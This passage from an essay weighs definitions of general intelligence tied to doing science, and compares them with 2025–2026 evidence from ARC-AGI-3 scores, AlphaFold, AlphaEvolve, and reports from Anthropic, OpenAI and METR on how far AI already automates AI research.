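Efficiency matters less for the science-based definition. A machine that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person could still master a new field, and might do so overnight with enough computing power. That would count as learning under Arbital's wording. Needing so much practice becomes a serious handicap where experience is scarce or expensive, as it often is in science. Experiments take time and money, and a new field has hardly any textbooks to train on.

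### Ideas that nobody handed over

Under Chollet's formula, a system scores lower the more information it uses, but the formula doesn't distinguish concepts the system borrowed from concepts it formed. Benson-Tilsen cares most about that distinction, which he draws with the word "originary".

His example is a child learning about chairs. He thinks children form the concept largely on their own, rather than mainly copying it from adults, and then attach the word "chair" to it. The child's concept isn't novel, because billions of people had it before. Every novel idea is originary, since there was nobody to copy it from, but most originary ideas are reinventions.

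Benson-Tilsen has a good reason not to count only ideas that are new to the world. Doing so would exclude almost everything that children work out for themselves, and would make general intelligence seem to belong to a handful of inventors. He is interested in an ability that nearly everyone uses from infancy and that occasionally produces new science.

However, the distinction is hard for an outside observer to apply, because a reinvented idea and a copied one can look exactly alike. This is especially a problem with a language model, which may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of any idea that people have written about. Novelty is therefore the most practical evidence of originary thinking, even though it isn't what Benson-Tilsen means by the term.

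He set out most of his case against language models in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He thinks their concepts are fixed and partial. A model can combine them in new ways and draw conclusions from them, but it doesn't rebuild them to suit a new situation as people do, and it will eventually fail to follow an analogy that a person would find easy.

He argues that people tend to overlook this because they apply to language models an inference that works for humans. Someone who talks sensibly about category theory can usually also recognise the same structures in an unfamiliar setting and say what would happen if a definition changed. Language models can produce the sentences without those abilities. Their training favours tasks that are short, easy to score and well covered by existing examples, but a good deal of understanding shows only in work that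 is none of these.

Poor sample efficiency is part of the same argument. When a model seems to understand something as a person does, it has learned from far more data, so its performance is weaker evidence of an underlying ability to learn. Benson-Tilsen tried to quantify this with the 300-fold reduction in training data that he did not expect soon. In the dialogue with Demski, he says he doesn't think a language model would perform as well as the leading models of 2025 if it were trained on ten times as much data as a clever, well-read person gets from books by the age of 40.

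Counting books probably makes the gap look larger than it is. A 40-year-old reader has also spent decades seeing, handling things and talking to people, and was born with whatever evolution had put into the brain. A language model starts with almost nothing. Chollet's formula would count that inheritance against the human, and he says that a system with less innate knowledge than people is at a disadvantage in such comparisons. Still, the adjustment would have to be very large to close a gap of several hundredfold.

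### Whether the weakness is permanent

Demski agrees that the models of 2025 did badly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people do, and that a person who knew everything a language model knows could do many things that the model can't. He disagrees about how fundamental these weaknesses are.

Demski used to believe that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, couldn't represent concepts the way people do, so a model had to memorise many cases where a person needs one general rule. He changed his mind because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. According to Demski, Transformer-based models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, after some changes to the design and more passes over the same text. His earlier view implied that this was impossible.

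Benson-Tilsen asked whether this just meant that the models did much worse. Demski replied that the budgets were small, and that a larger effort might plausibly match or exceed GPT-4 on a human amount of data. The BabyLM result is reasonable evidence that the Transformer design doesn't rule out learning a language from as little text as people need, but Demski's extrapolation to GPT-4 is a guess. The competition tests language competence, while Benson-Tilsen's complaint is mainly about forming concepts.

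Demski adds that larger models generally learn more from the same data. He compares a current model to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which does well on questions that resemble the textbook and badly on others. He suggests it may simply need a bigger brain. But he expects size to help only a little with creating new concepts while working on an unfamiliar problem, and new methods to help much more.

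How much a model depends on copying also varies with how developers train it, as Demski explains. A model that only imitates human text can at best do what people can write down in large quantities. If people rate its answers, the limit becomes what they can recognise as good. For many problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, so a model can try many lines of reasoning and train on the ones that succeed, even if nobody has written them down. This is an exception to the claim that everything in a model comes from its human data, but it applies only where a reliable check exists.

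The most ambitious reply concerns what a model could reach even if it never had an originary idea. Someone at a live debate between the two had suggested that language models might arrive at the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. No human expert comes near this, because nobody has read everything. A chemist may know half of an answer and a geologist the other half, without the two ever meeting. Demski thinks a system with this ability would answer questions better than any human expert and would arguably already be quite dangerous.

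He adds an "inductive closure", which also includes the general rules one can infer from known examples. As evidence that models can do some of this, he cites work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on a computer function's inputs and outputs without identifying the function. The models could sometimes write out its code. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because, as he understands the experiment, the models already had the ingredients and only learned to connect them to a new label, like the child learning the word "chair" after she has the concept.

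Demski worries that sceptics can always give this kind of answer, because whenever a model does something that looks creative, they can decide that it was merely applying existing knowledge. He also admits that his own experience gave him doubts about the deductive closure. Language models explained category theory to him with no mistakes he could find, but made basic errors when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unusual way. When he asked for proofs of new theorems, they tended to assume the conclusion. He compares them to students who have memorised the textbook but never done the exercises.

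These examples no longer describe the best systems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. That is much more than repeating a textbook, and it favours Demski's view of how far models can get by reasoning from what they know. But a correct proof doesn't by itself show whether the system needed any new concepts to find it.

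### Games without instructions

In the dialogue, Demski asked whether one could build a test for the ability that Benson-Tilsen found missing, perhaps something like ARC-AGI. Chollet began this series of puzzles in 2019 to put his ideas about measuring intelligence into practice. Each early puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Language models did poorly on these puzzles until late 2024, when developers began to train them to reason at length before answering.

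The later scores are hard to interpret, because developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours while reasoning about a puzzle, although the testers had not told it which number stood for which colour. Its training data presumably included puzzles in the same format.

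ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions or stated goal. To win, the player has to try things, notice what changes, guess what counts as success and plan how to get there. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely only on the kind of basic expectations about objects and space that Chollet listed. The foundation keeps 110 of the games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

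Scores depend on how many actions the player needs the first time it plays a game. For each level, testers divide the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the AI took, and square the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25 percent for that level. If the AI needed 100, it gets 1 percent. Later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

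The foundation says humans can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each one, and a game could qualify if at least two of them finished it. So some people can solve each game without preparation, but an average person wouldn't necessarily solve them all.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any AI model, 0.50 percent. Testers stop an AI once it has used five times as many actions as a human, and a system that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4 percent. Opus 4.6 was therefore failing most levels, not just finishing them slowly. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16 percent, according to the foundation's page on that model.

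GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model receives. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the earlier part of a long session so the model can keep using it. The higher-scoring run cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

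Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent on the same harness. That is still a very large improvement between two models from the same company.

In Chollet's terms, Astra did well at acquiring a skill from little experience. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it took 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average. The designers checked that random play almost never solves a level, so trying moves at random wouldn't produce these figures. Anyone who claimed in 2025 that systems built on language models couldn't quickly learn the rules of an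 unfamiliar environment would now have to give up that claim, at least for environments of this kind.

The results are weaker as a comparison of intelligence in Chollet's full sense, because the score includes only part of the denominator in his formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. But the actions in a game are only the last part of a model's experience, and the score leaves out everything the model took in during training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use a test of this sort to benchmark systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. Astra has vastly more knowledge than a newborn, and so do the human players, many of whom have played video games.

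Much of what a model knows is irrelevant to these games, and the formula barely penalizes irrelevant knowledge. Practice on similar games would be the problem. The foundation can keep its test games secret, but it can't inspect everything a company trains on, and ARC-AGI-3 had been public for more than five months when Astra came out. Such practice is still a concern, though the private games differ enough from the public ones to make it less serious than it was for the grid puzzles.

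There is also some evidence about forming concepts. According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote down the workings of unfamiliar games as logical rules and made up a shorthand to keep track of them. Nobody gave the model those rules, so this resembles what Benson-Tilsen says is missing. He could reply that the model was again assembling familiar pieces, because the designers built the games from objects, movement and simple physics. But human players do the same, and it would be odd to call it learning only when they do it.

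Benson-Tilsen had already made a more general objection in 2025. He thinks benchmarks are a poor way to test the important abilities, since their tasks nearly always take little time, have a clear measure of success and resemble each other. ARC-AGI-3's games resemble each other less than the tasks in most benchmarks do, but people were supposed to finish each game in about 20 minutes, and a player either wins or doesn't. Live Science reports that the foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of AGI either, because the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same result.

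### Learning that lasts

A person who works out how to play a game on Monday still knows it on Tuesday. Most language models don't change while people use them, so what a model picks up in one conversation is gone in the next unless someone stores it. Researchers call it "continual learning" when a system keeps learning after its release without losing what it learned before.

The simplest form of learning is retaining information for the length of one task. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that two settings had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. One retained the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long sessions. With both on, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level in official testing. Astra's two scores show the same effect. According to TNW, Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort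 set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness at full effort.

Each comparison kept the model's weights fixed, so the harness didn't make the model any better at working out a rule. Most likely, the models had been discovering how the games worked and then losing part of what they found. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore result from poor memory as much as from poor learning, and some of the earlier pessimism about language models may have come from confusing the two.

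These settings also differ from the aids that did badly in the foundation's tests. A team at Duke University built a harness around a few of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. That harness contained human ideas about how to play, whereas retaining a model's own reasoning is useful for almost any long task and involves no hints about this one.

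Keeping notes within a game is still far from learning a profession. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately all different, so a player gains little on the fiftieth game from having played the first 49. This protects the test from memorisation, but the score doesn't measure whether a system builds on what it learned in earlier games. Chollet's formula has the same gap, because for simplicity he assumes that a system starts afresh with each task, although he says that one could extend the definitions to learning over a lifetime. Science depends on accumulated learning, and a researcher may need years with a subject before having a useful idea about it.

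One remedy would be to keep adjusting a model's weights as it works. Benson-Tilsen argued in *Views on when AGI comes* that this wouldn't be enough. If the updates worked like existing training, the model would slowly gain more partial concepts, mostly from what was in the data, but it still wouldn't pick up new analogies quickly or rebuild its old ideas. He lists continual learning among the things that people say are all AGI still needs, along with memory and self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. He warns that a working example of such an idea may be much weaker than the idea in general. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by self-play, but children's play is far richer.

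Demski agrees that a language model's ability to learn is quite limited after training, but he expects progress to come in another way. Models can take in more and more text at once, and developers keep training them to make better use of their own written reasoning. He imagines a model that gets better at proving theorems until it can improve further only by inventing new abstractions as it writes.

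On this view, a system might learn a new field without any change to its weights, by writing down what it finds and rereading it. Human science also depends heavily on written records. But a person who returns to old notes has often changed in the meantime, and may understand them in a way they couldn't when they wrote them. If a model's weights are fixed, any improvement in its understanding has to come from the notes themselves.

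## Specialist tools and the systems that could invent them

AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, which no person can do. A protein is a chain of these small molecules, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does in the body. Measuring a shape in a laboratory can take months or years, while AlphaFold usually predicts one within minutes or hours. In 2020 it won CASP, a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, and many of its predictions were about as accurate as the measurements.

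AlphaFold is still a narrow system, because it can't do the work that produced it. According to Sotala (2020), researchers usually obtain an AI system for a task by considering the problem, defining a search space, setting an objective, and using an optimisation technique to find a system that does well. The last step is largely automatic, but AlphaFold's makers had to do the others themselves.

1. Choosing the problem. Biologists had wanted to predict structures for about fifty years, and earlier experiments suggested that the sequence generally determines the shape, so there was an answer to find. Somebody at DeepMind had to judge that the problem mattered and that AI methods were ready for it.

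2. Seeing which data carry the answer. A public archive held about 170,000 measured structures. Less obviously, there are clues in the sequences of related proteins from other species. If two distant positions in the chain tend to change together over the course of evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. Biologists knew this before DeepMind started.

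3. Designing the network. An earlier version won CASP in 2018, but it was not accurate enough for most laboratory purposes, and the team replaced the design instead of refining it. The new one had some geometry built in, such as the fact that if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.

4. Judging the result. AlphaFold does a little of this itself, since it estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. But people decided what accuracy biologists need, and people have to notice when a prediction conflicts with an experiment.

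No single person did all four jobs. The main AlphaFold paper has more than thirty authors, who relied on structures measured by thousands of biologists. The inventor was a team inside a research field. But unlike AlphaFold, any member of that team could have made some start on a different problem, such as forecasting the weather.

### What a system is able to consider

AlphaGo is narrow because its hypothesis space, though huge, contains only one kind of possibility. There are about 2 × 10^170 legal Go positions, vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but they are all Go positions. AlphaFold's hypothesis space covers part of the physical world, the ways a protein's atoms can be arranged in space, but these possibilities are also all of one kind and on one scale.

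Unlike a Go board, the physical world can't be represented completely, so, as Bensinger notes in an essay for MIRI, a general reasoner has to model it at many levels of detail and choose the level that suits the question. Someone developing a drug, for example, has to think about atoms when asking whether a molecule fits into a protein, about cells when asking whether it will reach the protein, and about people when asking whether patients will remember to take the drug.

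Bensinger adds that a general reasoner must be very selective about what it thinks about, because it could spend a lifetime on irrelevant details. AlphaGo has to be selective too, but its rules of thumb for ignoring bad moves can be specific to Go, while a scientist's have to work on very different kinds of problems, including new ones. Bensinger leaves open where a machine would get such general rules. The programmers might supply them, the training process might find them, or the system might work some of them out for itself.

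AlphaZero had an intermediate degree of generality. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was first trained on games between strong human players. AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules and learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. The same program learned all three, so people no longer had to supply expert knowledge of each game. But each game needed its own training run, and the network trained on chess couldn't play Go. As with language models, the program and its training process were together more general than the network they produced.

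AlphaZero also needed somebody to write down the rules. These determined which positions could occur, which moves were legal and who had won, so they supplied both the hypothesis space and the objective. Predicting the shape of a protein has no such rules, which is partly why AlphaFold required a separate team and several years.

One rough way to compare systems is by how much work people have to redo when the problem changes. DeepMind had to supply new rules and start a new training run to move AlphaZero from chess to shogi. It redesigned much of AlphaFold to extend it from proteins alone to proteins bound to DNA and other molecules. People would have to redo nearly everything to get from AlphaFold to a weather forecaster. A system that met the science-based definition of general intelligence could do this work itself.

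### Whether general reasoners will come first

Bensinger's essay for MIRI bears on whether a large enough set of narrow tools, each as good as AlphaFold, could take over science without anything general ever appearing. He suspects that somebody could in principle build a narrow system that matches smart people across all the work of one hard science, or that reliably performs open-heart surgery in an ordinary, messy operating theatre, but lacks the machinery to reason about the other sciences. However, he very strongly expects that people will find ways to build general reasoners that do these things before they figure out how to build narrow ones.

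The claim about possibility is plausible, but such a system would be narrow only in a loose sense, because it would be close to a general reasoner. The tasks involved in a science change over time. Biologists now work with techniques that didn't exist twenty years ago, and a machine that kept up with them would have to handle tasks its makers had never heard of. It would also need a fair amount of chemistry, physics and statistics.

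Bensinger supports the claim about order by comparing AI with evolution, which happened to produce general intelligence very early in the history of human technology. That argument has the weaknesses of any forecast that treats evolution as a guide to engineering. A better reason is the human effort that specialist tools require. For every new tool, people have to repeat the four jobs they did for AlphaFold, and a science contains a great many tasks. Past some number of tools, it may be easier to build one system that can do all four jobs.

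Several earlier predictions of this kind overestimated how general a system had to be. Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Some people then seriously predicted that superhuman Go would require general intelligence, but AlphaGo reached that level without it.

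These cases should make anyone cautious about saying that a particular task needs general intelligence. They are weaker evidence against Bensinger's two examples, because chess, Go and protein structure prediction each had an exact definition of success and a very large number of games or examples for the system to practise on. A whole science has no exact definition of success, and surgeons can't practise on patients by trial and error.

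By contrast, on language tasks that draw on knowledge of all kinds, a broad system came before a full set of good narrow ones. In the 2010s, developers built separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. Large language models then took over most of these tasks, though nobody had designed them for each one.

This favours Bensinger only in part. Language models are far broader than AlphaFold, but people still dispute whether they can form new concepts, which a general reasoner in his sense presumably must do. His claim contrasts narrow reasoners with general ones and barely covers systems in between. One of these might take over the work of a whole science before anybody builds a STEM-level AGI, and that would count against him even though the system was not narrow. Nobody has yet shown that any system matches people across all the work of a hard science, so the claim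 remains untested. It is testable, since a reliable robot surgeon that could not reason about physics would refute it.

### A collection of specialists

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people tend to imagine advanced AI as a single mind, when AI in practice consists of services such as translation, image recognition and search. A service in this sense performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. Sotala's entry adds that it delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. AlphaFold fits this description well.

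Developing a new service involves interpreting what the client wants, suggesting designs, building and testing them, monitoring how the finished system performs, and upgrading it. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate these tasks too. The result would be a large collection of specialised services that can develop further services for whatever anyone needs. In slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that automated service development "is general intelligence".

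But no component of the collection would have to be an AGI. Drexler describes the general ability as a "pool of functionality" that comes from coordinating many services, not as a thing or an agent. He thinks putting all of AI research into one self-improving agent would be harder than leaving it spread out, and no more useful.

This is possible because, as Drexler points out, one AI system can do the learning while another uses the result. Thousands of self-driving cars can send their driving data to one development centre, which trains a better driving program and sends it back. No car has to learn by itself. In the same way, AlphaFold can stay unchanged while something else produces its successor.

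His example of translation also shows that a tool can need broad knowledge to do a single task. A perfect translator might need to know a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, but it would only turn one text into another. Its hypothesis space would be far wider than AlphaFold's, but it still couldn't choose a scientific problem or design the system to solve it.

The science-based definition seems to apply to the whole collection. Arbital's definition requires a machine that can master domains it had no inkling of at the start. The collection would do this by building a new service, much as a company enters a new market by hiring people who know it. Benson-Tilsen's version fits even more easily, because he compares AGI with humanity, which is also a collection of specialists. Bensinger's phrase "basic mental machinery" suggests a single mind, but it doesn't require the machinery to be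 in one program.

Whether a collection of AI services counts as AGI depends largely on who does the four jobs. DeepMind and AlphaFold together could take up almost any scientific problem, but only because DeepMind includes people. Drexler wrote in 2019 that humans still had to define the search space for automated searches, and he expected both this and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. As long as they do, the general intelligence in the collection is partly human, and the definition doesn't apply to the software. If services could do all four jobs for a field that nobody had prepared them for, the collection would meet the learning condition, and it would be odd to deny that it was AGI merely because the software came in many pieces.

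A supporter of Bensinger's view could answer that one of the pieces would have to be a general reasoner, because recognising that a strange new problem needs a strange new tool requires a very wide hypothesis space. Drexler could reply that different services might propose, criticise and test ideas until a good one emerged, with none of them understanding the whole. Human science works a bit like this, but every scientist is already a general intelligence, so its success doesn't show whether a group of specialist systems could do the same.

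AI companies in 2026 combine elements of both pictures. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The work is spread across many agents, as Drexler expected, but they run on the company's Claude models, which are broad language models rather than separately built specialists.

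### How much of the inventing AI does

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is a clear early case of AI that invents algorithms. A person supplies a program and a way to score it. A language model then suggests changes, a computer scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice. Anyone can check this result. AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, which Google says shortened their training by about 1 percent.

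AlphaEvolve does much of the design work, but people choose the problem and the measure of success. It works only where a computer can score the results.

Anthropic has published a similar but more demanding test. Each time it releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

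Anthropic warns that the 52-fold speedup depends on how much waste there was in the original code, and doesn't mean that training real models has become 52 times faster. The comparisons between models and with the human are more informative. On this task, Claude went from somewhat below what a skilled person achieves in a morning to far above it within a year. Anthropic reported these figures itself, and had set the goal and the scoring method beforehand.

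Another of Anthropic's experiments gave agents more freedom to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Scores ran from zero, if the strong model did no better than the weak one alone, to 100 percent, if it did as well as it would have after learning from correct answers. Two human researchers scored 23 percent after about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and scored 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Again, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which suggests that a high score on a small version of a problem can overstate what the agents have found.

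There is less evidence about judgment, but Anthropic has some. It took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20 percent of the time.

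In September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure AI's role across all of its AI research, using a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, where the AI "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, Mint reports. At the highest level, a system would identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and put it to use without any human involvement. Those steps are close to what AlphaFold's makers did. Anthropic found that none of its research had reached that level.

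Claude supplied most of the judgments behind this index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude examined how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. These judges may be fairly accurate, but if Claude models tend to overrate AI's contribution, both will probably do so. The rise since February is likely to be more reliable than the index's level if the judges erred to a similar extent throughout.

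In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it now has an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted what its agents wrote by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

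These systems can now do much of the third job in creating AlphaFold, designing and improving the network, and part of the fourth. Given the archive of measured structures and the CASP scoring method, they might well produce a good predictor. That wouldn't prove much, because they have read about AlphaFold and whoever set the task would already have chosen the problem and found the data. A fairer test would be a problem for which nobody had yet thought of a suitable tool.

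### Faster tasks and faster progress

AI research has sped up by less than one would expect from how much of the work AI does. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a survey in March, the median researcher estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, likewise points to evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

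Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to its own organisation. If a share *p* of some work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that improving code took up half the time spent on AI research, and that AI made it 52 times faster. Research as a whole would be only about 1.96 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. Even if improving code took no time, research would be at most twice as fast. The work that people still do therefore limits how fast research can go, and this work currently includes choosing problems and checking results. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites a later study by Anthropic, which found that the company's agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human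 input.

Anthropic assessed its own pace of progress and found no sustained doubling caused by AI. METR later examined the question from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to unpublished results and to Anthropic's staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80 percent of the improvement to the use of AI in research. If this means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is less than a doubling, so the two findings are compatible, but the confidence interval is wide enough that AI could have caused one.

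METR's estimate is the closest to an outside check on these claims, but it is not fully independent because it relies on Anthropic's own index of test results. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence in this area as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

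METR found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions play a small part so far, with signs that this could soon change. A company could therefore speed up its research a great deal without having a system that meets the science-based definition. That faster research can also shorten the time until somebody builds a system that chooses its own problems, even if the tools used can't do so themselves. In its earlier review, METR criticised Anthropic's risk assessment for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

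## What counts as doing science, and how far AI systems do it

Scientific work has roughly six steps: choosing a question, forming the concepts needed to think about it, proposing an explanation, designing and running a test, interpreting the result, and revising the explanation if it fails. Researchers rarely go through them in order, and many never do all six. The list still helps in judging AI systems, because a system can be superhuman at one step and very poor at another.

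Two problems in astronomy show how much the steps differ. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried the same kind of explanation on a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, but this time nobody found a planet. Albert Einstein finally explained the drift in 1915 with general relativity, which treats gravity as a curvature of space and time.

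Le Verrier predicted Neptune's position using only concepts that every astronomer already had. Explaining Mercury's orbit took a new concept, which Einstein supplied. Faster calculation with the old concepts would probably only have sped up the search for a planet that didn't exist. Both men were doing science, so a definition of AGI that requires "doing science" has to say whether work like Le Verrier's is enough.

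### Bensinger's threshold

A reader of *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* asked Bensinger whether reasoning on a par with humans meant matching one person or all of humanity, and if one person, which. Bensinger answered that he meant a system at least as productive as a scientist who makes a variety of original contributions to a field that requires a good understanding of the physical world. The system doesn't have to do Nobel-level work, but it has to be "fully doing science".

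He tentatively suggested setting the threshold at the top 5 percent of Americans with STEM doctorates, and guessed that people with such doctorates might be in the top 1 percent of Americans for STEM ability. Together these guesses set the threshold at about one American in 2,000. He also wants it to include running experiments and using physical tools, so a system that could only write papers would not meet it.

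This is a level of performance, and the "basic mental machinery" in his definition is whatever makes it possible. He admits that the phrase is vague and that he doesn't know what the machinery consists of. He thought GPT-4 lacked some of it, based on his overall impression of how its output compared with that of top scientists.

Not knowing a field doesn't disqualify a system from being able to do science, because it lacks only information. A fair test would let the system study the field before judging its research.

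Children are a harder case. Bensinger's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who as a small boy presumably lacked some of the machinery for science but had something that would reliably develop into it. Bensinger concedes that the line between the two may not be sharp, since even the adult von Neumann kept picking up better ways of thinking. He didn't find it illuminating to compare GPT-4 to the young von Neumann, though he was unsure whether later models of the same kind would become as good at science as smart people.

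He thinks that nearly all humans have the machinery, because top scientists aren't a separate species and a few people could hardly be born with complicated mental equipment that everyone else lacks. Yet the performance he describes is beyond almost everyone. Both can be true if the performance is a way of recognising the machinery. People who never do research may well have it, and we assume so because they resemble people who do. We can't assume this about a machine, so we have to judge it by its results.

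For readers who disagree about what goes on inside AI systems, Bensinger offers a substitute definition: AI that matches smart humans across all the scientific work they do in one hard science. He expects such a system to generalise to the other sciences. He also suggests asking whether a system would build a superintelligence if given enough time, data and infrastructure. He thinks top human scientists would, but a million chimpanzees with billions of years would not. He calls passing this test neither necessary nor strictly sufficient, since some narrow and rather stupid learning process might also produce a superintelligence. Nobody could run the test either.

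Yudkowsky comes closest to describing the machinery, in a conversation that Bensinger quotes. He lists throwing away generalisations that used to work, inventing new ways to represent a question, and figuring out which questions to ask. He adds that a system would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where developers can't simulate a billion examples for it to train on. Most of this belongs to the first two of the six steps, which are the hardest to test.

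### Other definitions built on science

In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, coined the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He wanted to avoid the baggage of the term "AGI". PASTA is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It can be one system or a collection, and Karnofsky notes that it may be narrower than AGI. It could be useless at comedy or childcare, for example.

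The definition requires that progress not depend on people because, Karnofsky argues, human minds currently limit innovation and the human population grows slowly. If AI did all the work, including making more and better AI, new ideas would lead to more researchers, who would produce more new ideas. The definition doesn't specify how much progress has to speed up.

Karnofsky later considered full automation the weakest point in his argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* he asks what happens if AI can automate only 99 percent of what scientific progress needs. By Amdahl's law, if the remaining work took 1 percent of researchers' time, science could speed up by as much as 100 times, which would still be a large gain. But the remaining tasks, such as waiting for clinical trials and building laboratories, may take far more than 1 percent of the time.

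Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also dislikes the term "AGI". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he used the term "powerful AI" for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and engineering. It can work on a task by itself for days or weeks, and millions of copies can run at well above human speed. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment through a computer. This definition requires greater intellectual ability than Bensinger's. It requires less independence than Karnofsky's, because somebody can still give the system its tasks and answer its questions, as a manager does with an able employee.

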